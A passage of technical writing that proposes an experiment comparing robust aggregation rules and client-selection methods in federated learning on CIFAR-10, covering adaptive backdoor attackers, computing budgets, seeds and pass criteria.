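Existing methods are enough to run the comparison that would best inform a choice between the two families. It would use 20 clients with CIFAR-10 images, once with IID data and once with data that differs greatly between clients (Dirichlet parameter 0.1). Every method would be set to tolerate four malicious clients, and the actual number would be zero, four or six. All methods would start from the same initial model and be tested against the same two backdoors, one triggered by a pixel pattern and the other by a rare natural input such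 as a green car.

The attackers need the same aim and computing budget against every method, but they should adapt how they deliver the backdoor.

| Method | Setting | How the attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Median | No $f$ to set | Make small shifts in the same direction every round |
| Centred clipping with momentum | Radius tuned without an attack | Stay within the radius |
| FLAME | Cluster of at least 11 | Match the honest direction and use the full permitted length |
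| Group selection | Five groups of four | Submit a backdoored model with low clean loss from the last position |
| Basil | Pool of five | Train longer on clean data to win the loss test |

The computing budget must include loss tests and discarded training. Running a model forward on a batch takes roughly a third as much computing as a training step, so a Basil client with a pool of five uses up to 1.7 steps' worth of computing on tests for every training step. With an equal budget, it would take a little over a third as many training steps as a client under median aggregation. Group selection would train all five groups and keep only one group's work. A separate comparison at equal elapsed time would show how much waiting in the ring slows training.

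Group selection also needs reference data. The tester could set aside 1,000 labelled images for it, then rerun the other methods with fine-tuning on the same images. Otherwise, group selection might do better only because it had clean data. The tester could also train a model on the 1,000 images alone as a baseline.

Each setting needs at least 14 seeds, with new ring positions and groups for each seed. A defence could reasonably pass if its clean accuracy is within two points of undefended training without an attack, and its attack success rate stays within five points of a clean model's throughout the last tenth of training. For Basil, the worst honest client would have to meet both thresholds. The attackers should stay until the end in half the runs and leave midway in the others, to distinguish blocking a backdoor from overwriting it later.

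If the median, centred clipping or FLAME passed with four malicious clients and both selection methods failed, that would favour aggregation wherever most clients can safely be assumed honest. This result seems more likely than not, because when clean losses match, a malicious client trains last in the winning group in about one round in five.

If Basil or group selection passed and the aggregation rules failed with the same resources, the evidence would favour selection. A further series of tests with 12 malicious clients, a pool of 13 and 13 groups would test selection where it should have its greatest advantage. Passing there against backdoors would be strong evidence for selection, but passing only against sabotage would support a much narrower use. If every method passed after fine-tuning on the reference images, collecting better reference data would matter more than choosing between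 aggregation and selection.
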